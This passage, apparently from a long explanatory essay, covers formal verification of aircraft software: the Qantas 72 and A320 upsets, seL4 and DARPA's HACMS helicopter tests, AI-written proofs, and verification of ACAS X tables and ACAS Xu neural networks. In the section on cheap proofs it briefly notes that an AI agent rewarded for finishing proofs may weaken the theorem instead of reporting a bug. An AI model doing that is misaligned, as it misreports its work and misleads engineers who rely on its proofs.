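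The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

Proving the absence of run-time errors would not have prevented this, because the computers performed only legal operations. The relevant property is that no sequence of values from one unit can cause a dangerous pitch-down as long as the other two units are accurate. It must hold for every input, and two spikes 1.2 seconds apart violated it. Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the system in 1991 and 1992, but its engineers had not fully considered what frequent spikes would do. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm, and according to ATSB (2011), incorrect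 data from any one unit no longer affects it.

The case also shows that a very rare combination of inputs can still occur. ATSB knew of no other flight on which this weakness had caused a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. One event in 28 million hours is about 36 times the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one per billion hours. ATSB classified the effect as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, and found the rate acceptable for that level.

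### The A320 event of October 2025

Data can also be corrupted inside the computer. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 pitched down without a pilot command with the autopilot engaged. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall* identifies the flight as JetBlue 1230. The autopilot corrected the descent, but Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that the crew diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital.

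On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". The same day, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify one version of the elevator aileron computer, L104, before an affected aircraft's next passenger flight.

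ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* puts the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. On newer aircraft, the fix essentially reversed a recent software update and took at most a few hours, while some older ones needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 were in the group that might need the fix.

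The regulators are more cautious than Airbus about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

If radiation caused the failure, a proof about the source code would not cover it, because such a proof assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it. A particle that flips a bit in memory breaks this assumption even if every sensor reading is correct. The investigators of flight 72 also considered a particle strike as a possible trigger in that case, but had too little evidence to decide. Engineers could tell an analyser that a stored value may change at any time, as they do for input registers.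 The analyser might then prove that the program never divides by zero after a bit flips, but not that the elevator stays where it should. Protecting the elevator requires hardware that detects corrupted memory, or software that checks important values before using them, and evidence that these protections work.

### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities do not require manufacturers to prove mathematically that their software is correct, whereas RATP required a formal method for line 14. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US industry body RTCA published in 2011 and which the FAA and EASA accept as a way to show that software meets their rules. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst failure the software could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace the code to written requirements, test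 it against them, and show that the tests exercised every decision in the program.

A supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer use formal methods to meet some of these objectives, including some that would otherwise require testing. The method must be sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false, and the manufacturer must state and justify every assumption, including the declared sensor ranges. DO-333 still requires tests on the actual computer, because an analysis of source code relies on the compiler, the processor and any operating system working correctly. Researchers have separately proved some operating-system kernels correct.

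Manufacturers therefore decide for themselves whether proof is worth the effort. Delmas and Souyris explain that Airbus adopted it because testing and manual review could hardly keep up with its growing software at a reasonable cost. Miné and Delmas report that certification authorities have recognized sound static analysis as a reliable method for aircraft software. This software follows rules that engineers wrote down. Components that learn from data do not fit DO-178C's demand for traceable requirements, and regulators are working on separate guidance for them.

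## A verified helicopter computer: proof against every incoming message

A helicopter that takes orders by radio may receive messages designed to make it fail, as well as false readings caused by a fault, like those on Qantas flight 72. The US defence research agency DARPA addressed this problem in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and a full-sized Boeing helicopter. Both relied on seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had proved correct.

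Hostile input strengthens the case for proof, because a proof that covers every input also covers the one an attacker picks. Butler and Finelli treated a program's inputs as a random stream, in which a rare fault seldom causes a failure. Suppose a program crashes on one of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit values. If ten random values arrive every second, the crash will take about 14 years to occur on average. An attacker who has studied the program can cause it with the first message.

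Many attacks use a message that misstates its own length. Suppose the first byte of a message gives the number of data bytes that follow, and the program copies that many into a 64-byte area of memory. The real ground station never sends more than 40 bytes. If an attacker sends 200, the program overwrites the 136 bytes after that area, perhaps with the attacker's own instructions. If the program first rejects every length above 64, it is easy to prove that the copy stays within bounds for all 256 values of the first byte.

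### The seL4 proof

In the 2000s, an aircraft ran far more code than anyone could prove correct by hand, so researchers began with the kernel, which can contain damage caused by other programs. The kernel controls memory and decides which program runs and which programs may communicate, so anyone who controls it controls the whole computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which performs only these basic functions and leaves everything else, such as network drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

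Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel may do. An executable specification sits between the two and adds data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.

One kernel operation chooses which program runs next. The abstract specification lets the kernel choose any program that is ready, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification goes through lists of programs in order of priority and takes the first one that is ready. The C code does the same using pointers. If three programs are ready, the abstract specification allows four outcomes and the executable specification allows one. The researchers proved that the C code does only what the executable specification does, and that the executable specification's choice is always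 one the abstract specification allows. This method, called refinement, was also used for the Paris line 14 software, but here programmers wrote and optimized the C code by hand instead of generating it.

If the abstract specification rules out an error, that error never occurs in the C code. According to Lin (2026, *Paper Notes*), the kernel cannot crash or do anything that the C language leaves undefined. This holds for every request from every program, including any an attacker wrote.

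The project later proved that the specification itself keeps programs apart. Programs on seL4 hold "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that permit them to use a piece of memory or send messages to another program. Let W(p) be the set of memory locations that program p may write to. To protect a flight program from a camera program, designers need this invariant:

W(camera) ∩ W(flight) = ∅

The initial capabilities keep the flight program's memory separate from the camera software's and give no program a way to pass memory from one to the other. Every kernel operation then preserves this separation, whatever the programs request. An attacker could replace every line of the camera software and still be unable to alter the flight program's memory.

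The 2009 proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years. According to Lin's notes, about 11 of these went into seL4 itself, and most of the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code, which prepares the machine for the kernel, were correct. seL4's developers have since extended the proof to the binary code on some processors, so users of those versions need not trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the hardware. A flipped bit in memory, as may have happened on the A320 in October 2025, can give a program access that the kernel never granted.

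Users also depend on the specification being correct. If it mistakenly allowed one program to read another's messages, the C code could allow it too.

### From the quadcopter to the Little Bird

Before HACMS, researchers had hijacked undefended drones through flaws in their network drivers, as *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) recounts. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the programme's researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter that all of them could use, and Boeing engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only they could access. On the quadcopter, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of 100,000 lines of code using formal methods, according to DARPA (2025).

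The engineers began with a formal model of the architecture, which listed the software components and specified which ones could send messages to which others. They wrote components in languages that guarantee security properties such as memory safety, which prevents a malformed message from making a component write outside its own memory. seL4 enforced the separation between components, and a tool assembled the final system from the model.

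A red team of professional hackers tested the result at the end of each 18-month phase. Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016) identifies them as staff of the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, and reports that by May 2016 they had not broken into anything the programme had developed. According to an article reposted by Lifeboat, the hackers had six weeks for one test of the Little Bird and more access to the aircraft's network than a real attacker could expect.

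For the last test, in February 2017, the Little Bird took off from a Boeing facility in Mesa, Arizona, and flew its course autonomously while rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still flew safely. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA considered the software reliable enough to put two test pilots on board, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet hacked the system.

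The failed attacks provide evidence about the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works as modelled and that engineers gave each component the right capabilities.

None of these proofs covers whether the aircraft can detect an obstacle. If a crane had gone up on the planned route the day before, the helicopter could fly into it even though every component handled its messages correctly and none could interfere with another. Even if the helicopter had a program that used camera images to avoid obstacles, a compromised camera could send it a picture of clear sky. Isolation blocks only the channels that the designers have forbidden, and this picture would arrive through a permitted one, as the false angles did on flight 72.

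A hostile command can also arrive through a permitted channel. If an attacker takes over the ground station, the aircraft receives orders in the correct format from the correct sender. The 2025 paper on drones describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring when either is used alone.

Engineers are now applying seL4 to newer aircraft. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports an initial integration of seL4 with its RapidEdge mission software, in which collision avoidance is one of several components and sensor data arrive over a network. The kernel can guarantee that the other components do not tamper with the avoidance program, but engineers must show separately that the program avoids collisions.

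### Bugs in verified software

When software that has been proved correct still contains bugs, their locations indicate how useful each proof was. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to examine IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which are distributed systems, meaning that several servers cooperate by exchanging messages. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

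The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. The researchers found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching, though they had found many protocol bugs in unverified distributed systems. This contrast strongly supports the proofs within their scope.

Jones (2017) objected to this comparison on a system safety mailing list. The money spent on proof could have gone to testing and review instead, so the fair comparison is with systems that received equal effort by other methods. The study did not make that comparison, so it doesn't show whether proof was the best use of the money.

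MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification can require too little. For instance, it might require a server to carry out each request, but not say that the server must do so only once. A payment server that charged a customer twice for one request would still meet that specification.

*Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and checks whether compilers translate them correctly. Over three years it found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. The compilers tested included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the original program.

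Csmith found CompCert's wrong-code bugs in parts that the proof did not cover. It also exposed a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available, because the model omitted this limit. By early 2011, Csmith had tested a newer version for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong-code error. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers as finding it "striking" that CompCert had none of the middle-end (optimization) bugs they had found in all other compilers.

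A more recent case is harder to judge because the two companies are in dispute. Symbolic Software (2026) reported six vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. It complains that Cryspen ignored four of them, including the two most serious, in its public response but then adopted the proposed fixes. Symbolic Software also reports bugs in the verified code itself.

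### AI systems that write proofs

At seL4's rate, a proof of a million lines of C would take more than 2,000 person-years. AI has reduced that effort. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. A small program, the proof checker, examines every step, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof. If the proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

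Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the company Theorem proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic extended the claim being tested from those inputs to every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them.

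The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, when it runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget on a model of Linux and the RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Anthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times as many as for seL4, and says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

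This resembles what Astrée proves about Airbus software and has the same limitation, but it covers ordinary libraries whose programmers never planned for verification. For zlib, a compression algorithm, Anthropic went further and proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard.

At Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified machine code from the messaging service Signal in *AlphaProof Code*. They proved something closer to what users care about. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the proof checker Lean. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging built from Signal's library, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify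 a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proof also excludes group chats, the phone apps, key generation and "side-channel" attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

The start-up Harmonic sells a similar service for software and chips. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle*, a conventional compiler translates the customer's code into Lean, and an AI system then searches for the proof. Customers can describe a property in plain English and let the AI formalize it. Harmonic's example, "The response is never longer than the request", would have prevented Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory by overstating the length of a message. In one case study, Aristotle made the arithmetic library LibTomMath 31–38% faster and proved that the new version meets the same specification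 as the old. In another, it found bugs in a Tensordyne chip design that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, including the standard C library, so users do not have to trust the compiler.

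Human effort has fallen even faster than these sizes suggest. Theorem Labs had AI translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and prove the translation correct, with about two days of human work. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years.

### When proof is cheap

A proof checker cannot determine whether the definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem states the property people wanted to prove. When people spent years on a proof, they also spent years thinking about these questions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck, and collects evidence that AI often gets both wrong.

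A formal model can differ from the code it is supposed to describe. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers, it essentially reproduced a published description of the algorithm that Etcd is based on. The model passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

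An AI system can also change the theorem when translating it. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI system translated the statement into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false statement. Similarly, if the assumptions about the braking robot required its brakes to deliver both at least 5 m/s² and at most 4 m/s², one could prove that it never hits the wall and also that it always does.

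Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. Using a second AI system as a judge helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug.

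Engineers can fix some of these problems. A conventional translator, such as Harmonic's, applies the same rules to every program, so correcting a faulty rule fixes the error everywhere. Engineers can also run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. Neither check shows whether the property is the right one, so a person still has to read the specification, which may be long. Readers of the Signal proof have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the number of lines of C in seL4.

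Many of the important rules a program must follow were never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. A proof that a program never crashes does not rule out these bugs, and nobody can prove that a program follows a rule until someone has stated it.

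The rule is much easier to state for a message handler than for a helicopter in flight. "No message makes the program write outside its memory" involves only the program and its processor, and engineers can check their model of the processor against the manufacturer's manual. Proving that "the helicopter never hits an obstacle" also requires a model of the wind, the rotor, the sensors and whatever else is in the air. AI can draft that model as quickly as it writes the proof, but engineers still have to measure how the helicopter flies to find out whether the model is right.

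## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking every encounter

The environment model can be short if the only obstacle is one other aircraft, because most aircraft fly straight most of the time. Researchers have used such models to examine ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems developed under the FAA. The version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns.

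The specification for both systems forbids a near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The other aircraft, called the intruder, must never enter a cylinder around the equipped aircraft that has a radius of 500 ft and extends 100 ft above and below it.

No system can prevent a collision from every starting state. If two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no manoeuvre will separate them in time. Researchers therefore ask in which states a given piece of advice guarantees safety, and whether ACAS X gives safe advice whenever it exists.

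### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large passenger aircraft already carried an older system, TCAS, which the FAA began developing in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. It has prevented many more, but in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

The designers of ACAS X modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the probability of moving from each state to another under each advisory, and a score for each outcome. A near mid-air collision has a large negative score, and issuing an advisory has a small negative score. A computer then calculated the expected total score of every advisory in every state and stored the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest table entries and generally issues the advisory with the highest score. It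 has 16 advisories for an encounter with one intruder, such as "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", and can also report "clear of conflict".

The small penalty for advisories keeps ACAS X from interrupting pilots so often that they might start to ignore it. Because of this penalty, the table balances the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert, so a high score does not mean that a collision is impossible.

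In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) considered the table too large to verify directly. They first proved which states each advisory is safe in, without using the table, and then compared the table's advice with these safe regions.

### The safe region for a climb advisory

Suppose ACAS X advises a pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (g/4, or about 8 ft/s²) until the aircraft reaches that rate. The pilot may climb harder, so infinitely many flight paths comply with the advisory. All of them lie on or above the path of a pilot who uses the minimum acceleration and climb rate. If the intruder stays below the disc around that lowest path, it also stays below the disc around every other permitted path.

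Let both aircraft start in level flight, heading straight towards each other at a closing speed of c, and let the pilot respond at once. The aircraft reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height above its starting altitude after t seconds, along the lowest path, is:

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) = 25t − 39 ft

If the intruder starts r feet away, it comes within 500 ft horizontally after (r − 500)/c seconds. By then, the climbing aircraft must be more than 100 ft above it. The gap keeps growing afterwards, so one check is enough. If the intruder starts h feet above the equipped aircraft, and needs at least 3.1 seconds to come within 500 ft, the advisory is safe when:

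h < 25(r − 500)/c − 39 − 100

For an intruder at the same altitude and a closing speed of 800 ft/s, this means a distance of more than about 4,900 ft.

The model allows pilots up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory. During the delay, the pilot may do anything within a limit on vertical acceleration, so the lowest path after a climb advisory now begins with a dive. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, set this limit at g/3. After five seconds of diving at that limit, the aircraft is 134 ft lower and descending at 54 ft/s. It takes about 30 seconds from the advisory to get 100 ft above its starting altitude, so the intruder must be at least 24,300 ft away. If the pilot flew level during the delay, 8,900 ft would be enough.

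The formula also covers encounters that are not head-on. As long as neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, the intruder follows a straight line relative to the equipped aircraft. If this line passes 300 ft to one side, it lies inside the disc for √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft on either side of the closest point. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on one with a disc of radius 400 ft.

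### The proof in KeYmaera X

Jeannin and colleagues stated the general claim in differential dynamic logic, the logic that Fulton and Platzer used for the braking car. A formula of the form p → [α]q means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. In simplified form, the claim for a pilot who responds at once is:

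safe → [(keep the advisory, or choose another that passes the test "safe"; choose any acceleration; fly)*] no near mid-air collision

"Fly" stands for three equations. The distance r shrinks at the closing speed c (r′ = −c), the relative height h changes with the relative vertical speed v (h′ = −v), and v changes with the chosen acceleration a (v′ = a). The aircraft may follow these equations for any length of time while the pilot complies with the advisory. The star means the whole sequence may repeat any number of times. The formula therefore covers every series of safe advisories and every way of complying with them, at every moment of the encounter.

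The safe region is the invariant. An intruder in the safe region for the current advisory stays there while the pilot complies, and no state in the region is a near mid-air collision. The team proved this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, which breaks the claim into statements about real numbers. The program Mathematica then decides these statements. Some had 18 variables, and most of the human effort went into simplifying them.

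Jeannin and colleagues described each region in two ways. The first description requires the intruder to be outside the disc around the lowest path at every time t, which is convenient for the proof but slow to evaluate. The second is a list of inequalities, like the one for h above, that a computer can evaluate quickly. Proving safety directly from the inequalities was much harder, so the team used the first description and proved that the two are equivalent. The disc size, speeds and accelerations remain symbols in the proof, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X with different values.

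### Comparing 648 billion states

The ACAS X table covers 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 possible previous advisories, which combine into about 648 billion states. The theorem already accounts for everything that can happen after a state, so the computer only had to look up each state's advisory and evaluate the inequalities. This took about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each.

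The researchers counted a state as a failure if the table's advisory did not meet the safety condition but another advisory did. Under the strict condition, an advisory must prevent a near mid-air collision even if the pilot follows it forever. They applied this condition to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". Between 14.8 and 15.5 billion failed, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. The 2015 paper had reported 15.2 billion failures among all 648 billion states, or 2.3%, for a pilot who responds after three seconds.

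The ACAS X designers regarded many of these failures as false alarms. When there is still plenty of time, the system deliberately gives mild advice or none, and strengthens it later if needed. When the researchers ran many of the failures through the full system, it often resolved the encounter this way. They therefore proved a second condition, under which an advisory passes if it is safe for a few seconds and a later advisory can keep the aircraft safe after that. Between 32 and 899 million states failed this condition, at most 0.14% of the total.

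The number of failures is a poor measure of safety, as the results for a pilot who barely changes vertical speed before responding show:

| Pilot follows first advisory after | Pilot follows second advisory after | Failures | States in which no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 s | 266 million | 11.03 billion |
| 1 s | 2 s | 100 million | 11.27 billion |
| 3 s | 5 s | 39 million | 11.51 billion |
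| 5 s | 7 s | 32 million | 11.64 billion |

The researchers count fewer failures when the pilot is slower, even though the encounters are no safer. A slower pilot leaves more states in which no advisory passes, and the researchers do not count these states as failures of the table.

Not all of the remaining failures are dangerous. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, because they allow for the worst permitted response and the pilot may do better. The second condition also requires a single follow-up advisory that works however the pilot responds to the first, while ACAS X can observe the pilot's response before choosing the follow-up. The count also gives every table entry equal weight, however rarely the situation occurs, including entries for aircraft climbing at 10,000 ft/min.

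Some failures did reveal faults. In one, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min, and the intruder is 4,000 ft away, 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. They are closing horizontally at 200 ft/s, so they pass after 20 seconds. If neither pilot does anything, the equipped aircraft climbs 660 ft in that time and the intruder descends 500 ft, which leaves them 560 ft apart. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who follows it at once levels off after climbing about 68 ft, and the intruder passes only 32 ft above. The ACAS X team had also found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it. For a similar case, Jeannin and colleagues report that the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet.

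### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, whereas real sensors have errors. It also assumes that the intruder never turns, climbs harder or levels off. It covers only encounters with a single intruder that has no collision avoidance system of its own, and it leaves out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is near.

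The researchers also checked only the states stored in the table, but a real encounter almost always falls between them. Suppose "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 8 at one entry, and "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 8 at the next. Halfway between them, interpolation gives scores of 5, 5 and 8, so ACAS X would choose "level off". Because "level off" is not the best advisory at either entry, the researchers would never have tested it there.

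For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. The theorem covers every state in the model, but it applies to ACAS X only where the system's advice falls within the safe regions, and the researchers checked this only at the table entries. They discussed with the developers whether ACAS X could use the safe regions as a run-time monitor, checking each advisory in flight and replacing any that failed.

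### An intruder that manoeuvres

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious weakness, because its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision and may choose the same direction. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed this assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* by treating the encounter as a game between two players. Their formulas resemble the earlier ones but mean that the pilot of the equipped aircraft has a winning strategy, one that prevents a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does within its limits.

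In one model, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a known limit. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot must allow for the worst case in advance. If the limit is g/8, the pilot accelerates at g/4 + g/8. The aircraft then separate with a relative acceleration of at least g/4, so the earlier safe region still applies. However, the pilot must reach the target climb rate relative to the intruder rather than the ground. The equipped aircraft must also be able to accelerate harder than the intruder, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

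In another model, the intruder can vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, for example by turning, but can't turn around and give chase. The safe region then has to work for every closing speed in that range. Cleaveland and colleagues proved this only for the strict condition. Their proof for the condition that allows later correction covers only an intruder that manoeuvres vertically. No model combines vertical and horizontal manoeuvres.

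The earlier theorem covers every pilot response that complies with the advisory, while the game theorem shows only that some response works, which the pilot must then choose. The researchers did not compare the new regions with the ACAS X table. The proofs also became longer and slower to check, from 163 steps and 18 seconds for the simplest model to 2,782 steps and 23 minutes for the one with a vertically manoeuvring intruder and later corrections.

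### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for existing aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. The networks need about 3 MB, according to Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Training sets the weights. Each ACAS Xu network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same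 altitude.

A network computes its scores directly for any input instead of interpolating between stored entries, so there is no finite list of entries to check. There is also no complete specification to verify it against. Clavière and colleagues point out that a trained network's expected behaviour is usually specified by a set of examples, which leaves open what should happen between them.

### Proving a property by splitting on each unit

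The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, x), so it passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are "on" (passing on their sum) and which are "off" (giving zero), the entire network reduces to a linear formula, which solvers can handle exactly.

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 10 and two ReLUs:

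y = max(0, x − 4) − max(0, x − 6)

We want to prove that y is never greater than 2. Ranges alone, like those that Astrée computes for Airbus software, are not enough. The first term lies between 0 and 6 and the second between 0 and 4, which shows only that y is at most 6. A solver can instead search for a counterexample, an input for which y > 2, by splitting the problem into four cases:

- If both units are off, then x ≤ 4 and y = 0.
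- If only the first is on, then x is between 4 and 6, and y = x − 4, which is at most 2.
- If both are on, then x ≥ 6 and y = (x − 4) − (x − 6) = 2.
- If only the second were on, x would have to be at most 4 and at least 6, which is impossible.

No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs.

Each unit can be on or off, so each additional unit doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver Reluplex avoids going through them all. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when it can't otherwise settle which one applies. Another tool, Reluval, calculates bounds that track how the units depend on the inputs, and divides the range of inputs into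 smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bak and Tran note in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) that such tools can be hard to scale to large networks and that rounding errors can make their results unsound.

Researchers used Reluplex to prove several properties of prototype ACAS Xu networks, for example that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call these properties only sanity checks because they do not guarantee safety over time.

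### From one output to a whole encounter

Aircraft can collide even when an open-loop property holds every second. Suppose the property requires the network to advise a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead. A network that alternates between strong left and strong right turns every second satisfies this property, but the aircraft keeps flying almost straight and hits the intruder.

Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed the closed loop of network and aircraft. They trained smaller networks for two simplified systems modelled on ACAS X, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. They divided the possible states into small cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the networks could issue in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until no new cells appeared. If the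 reachable set contains no near mid-air collision, the system is safe within the model. The method over-approximates what the aircraft can do because it treats every advisory found in a cell as possible throughout that cell.

Checking the system that advises turns required 74 million cells, 14.8 billion Reluval queries and 227 hours of processor time. The proof succeeded for aircraft flying at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, with an intruder that flies straight and a pilot who turns at exactly the advised rate. It failed when the researchers allowed the turn rates of both aircraft to vary slightly. They then retrained the networks to issue advisories more readily. The new version was safe for variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but it produced more alerts.

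When the researchers added position errors of up to 5% of the distance, they could not prove the system safe. In many cells, the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the researchers could not rule out that the advice would keep switching until the aircraft collided. The climb-and-descend system had a similar problem when the pilot took up to three seconds to respond, because the network could reverse an advisory before the pilot obeyed it. The proof for this system succeeded after the researchers added a rule against repeated reversals.

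### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran attempted a closed-loop proof for the original 45 networks over their full range of operation. This includes distances of up to 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles), speeds of 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the equipped aircraft and 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, and every angle between them. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory immediately and exactly. A proof under these favourable assumptions would have shown little about real flights, but a collision is strong evidence of a fault in the networks because neither sensor noise nor a slow response can have caused it.

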